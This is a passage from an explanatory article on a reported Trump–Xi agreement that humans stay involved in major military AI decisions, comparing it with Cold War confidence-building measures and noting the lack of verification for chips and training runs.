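Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under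 human control. An unwritten understanding that doesn't define a "major" operation would be hard to enforce even if someone were monitoring compliance.

Neither government has offered to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said that "we have to be careful". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he also said both leaders wanted regulations. Beijing's statements on the talks are less blunt and concern risk and human control, but War on the Rocks notes that AI is central to China's latest five-year plan, which aims for a leading position in science and technology.

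These agreements are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. They set no limits on training, chips or ability, and give neither side a right to inspect. The War on the Rocks article on the dialogue makes this distinction and finds reasons for modest hope in the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two agreed to create permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces called for by the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

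An incident channel would provide part of the procedure for a suspected breach by letting China ask about an alarm and the United States answer. But neither country has declared its chips or training runs to the other, so China would have nothing to check the answer against. MIRI's outline leaves such declarations to its second stage, and Trump's remarks in September suggest that even that stage is some way off.

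Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, which may shift the debate. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Congress could complicate policy through hearings and investigations but that Trump's preferences would remain influential. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.
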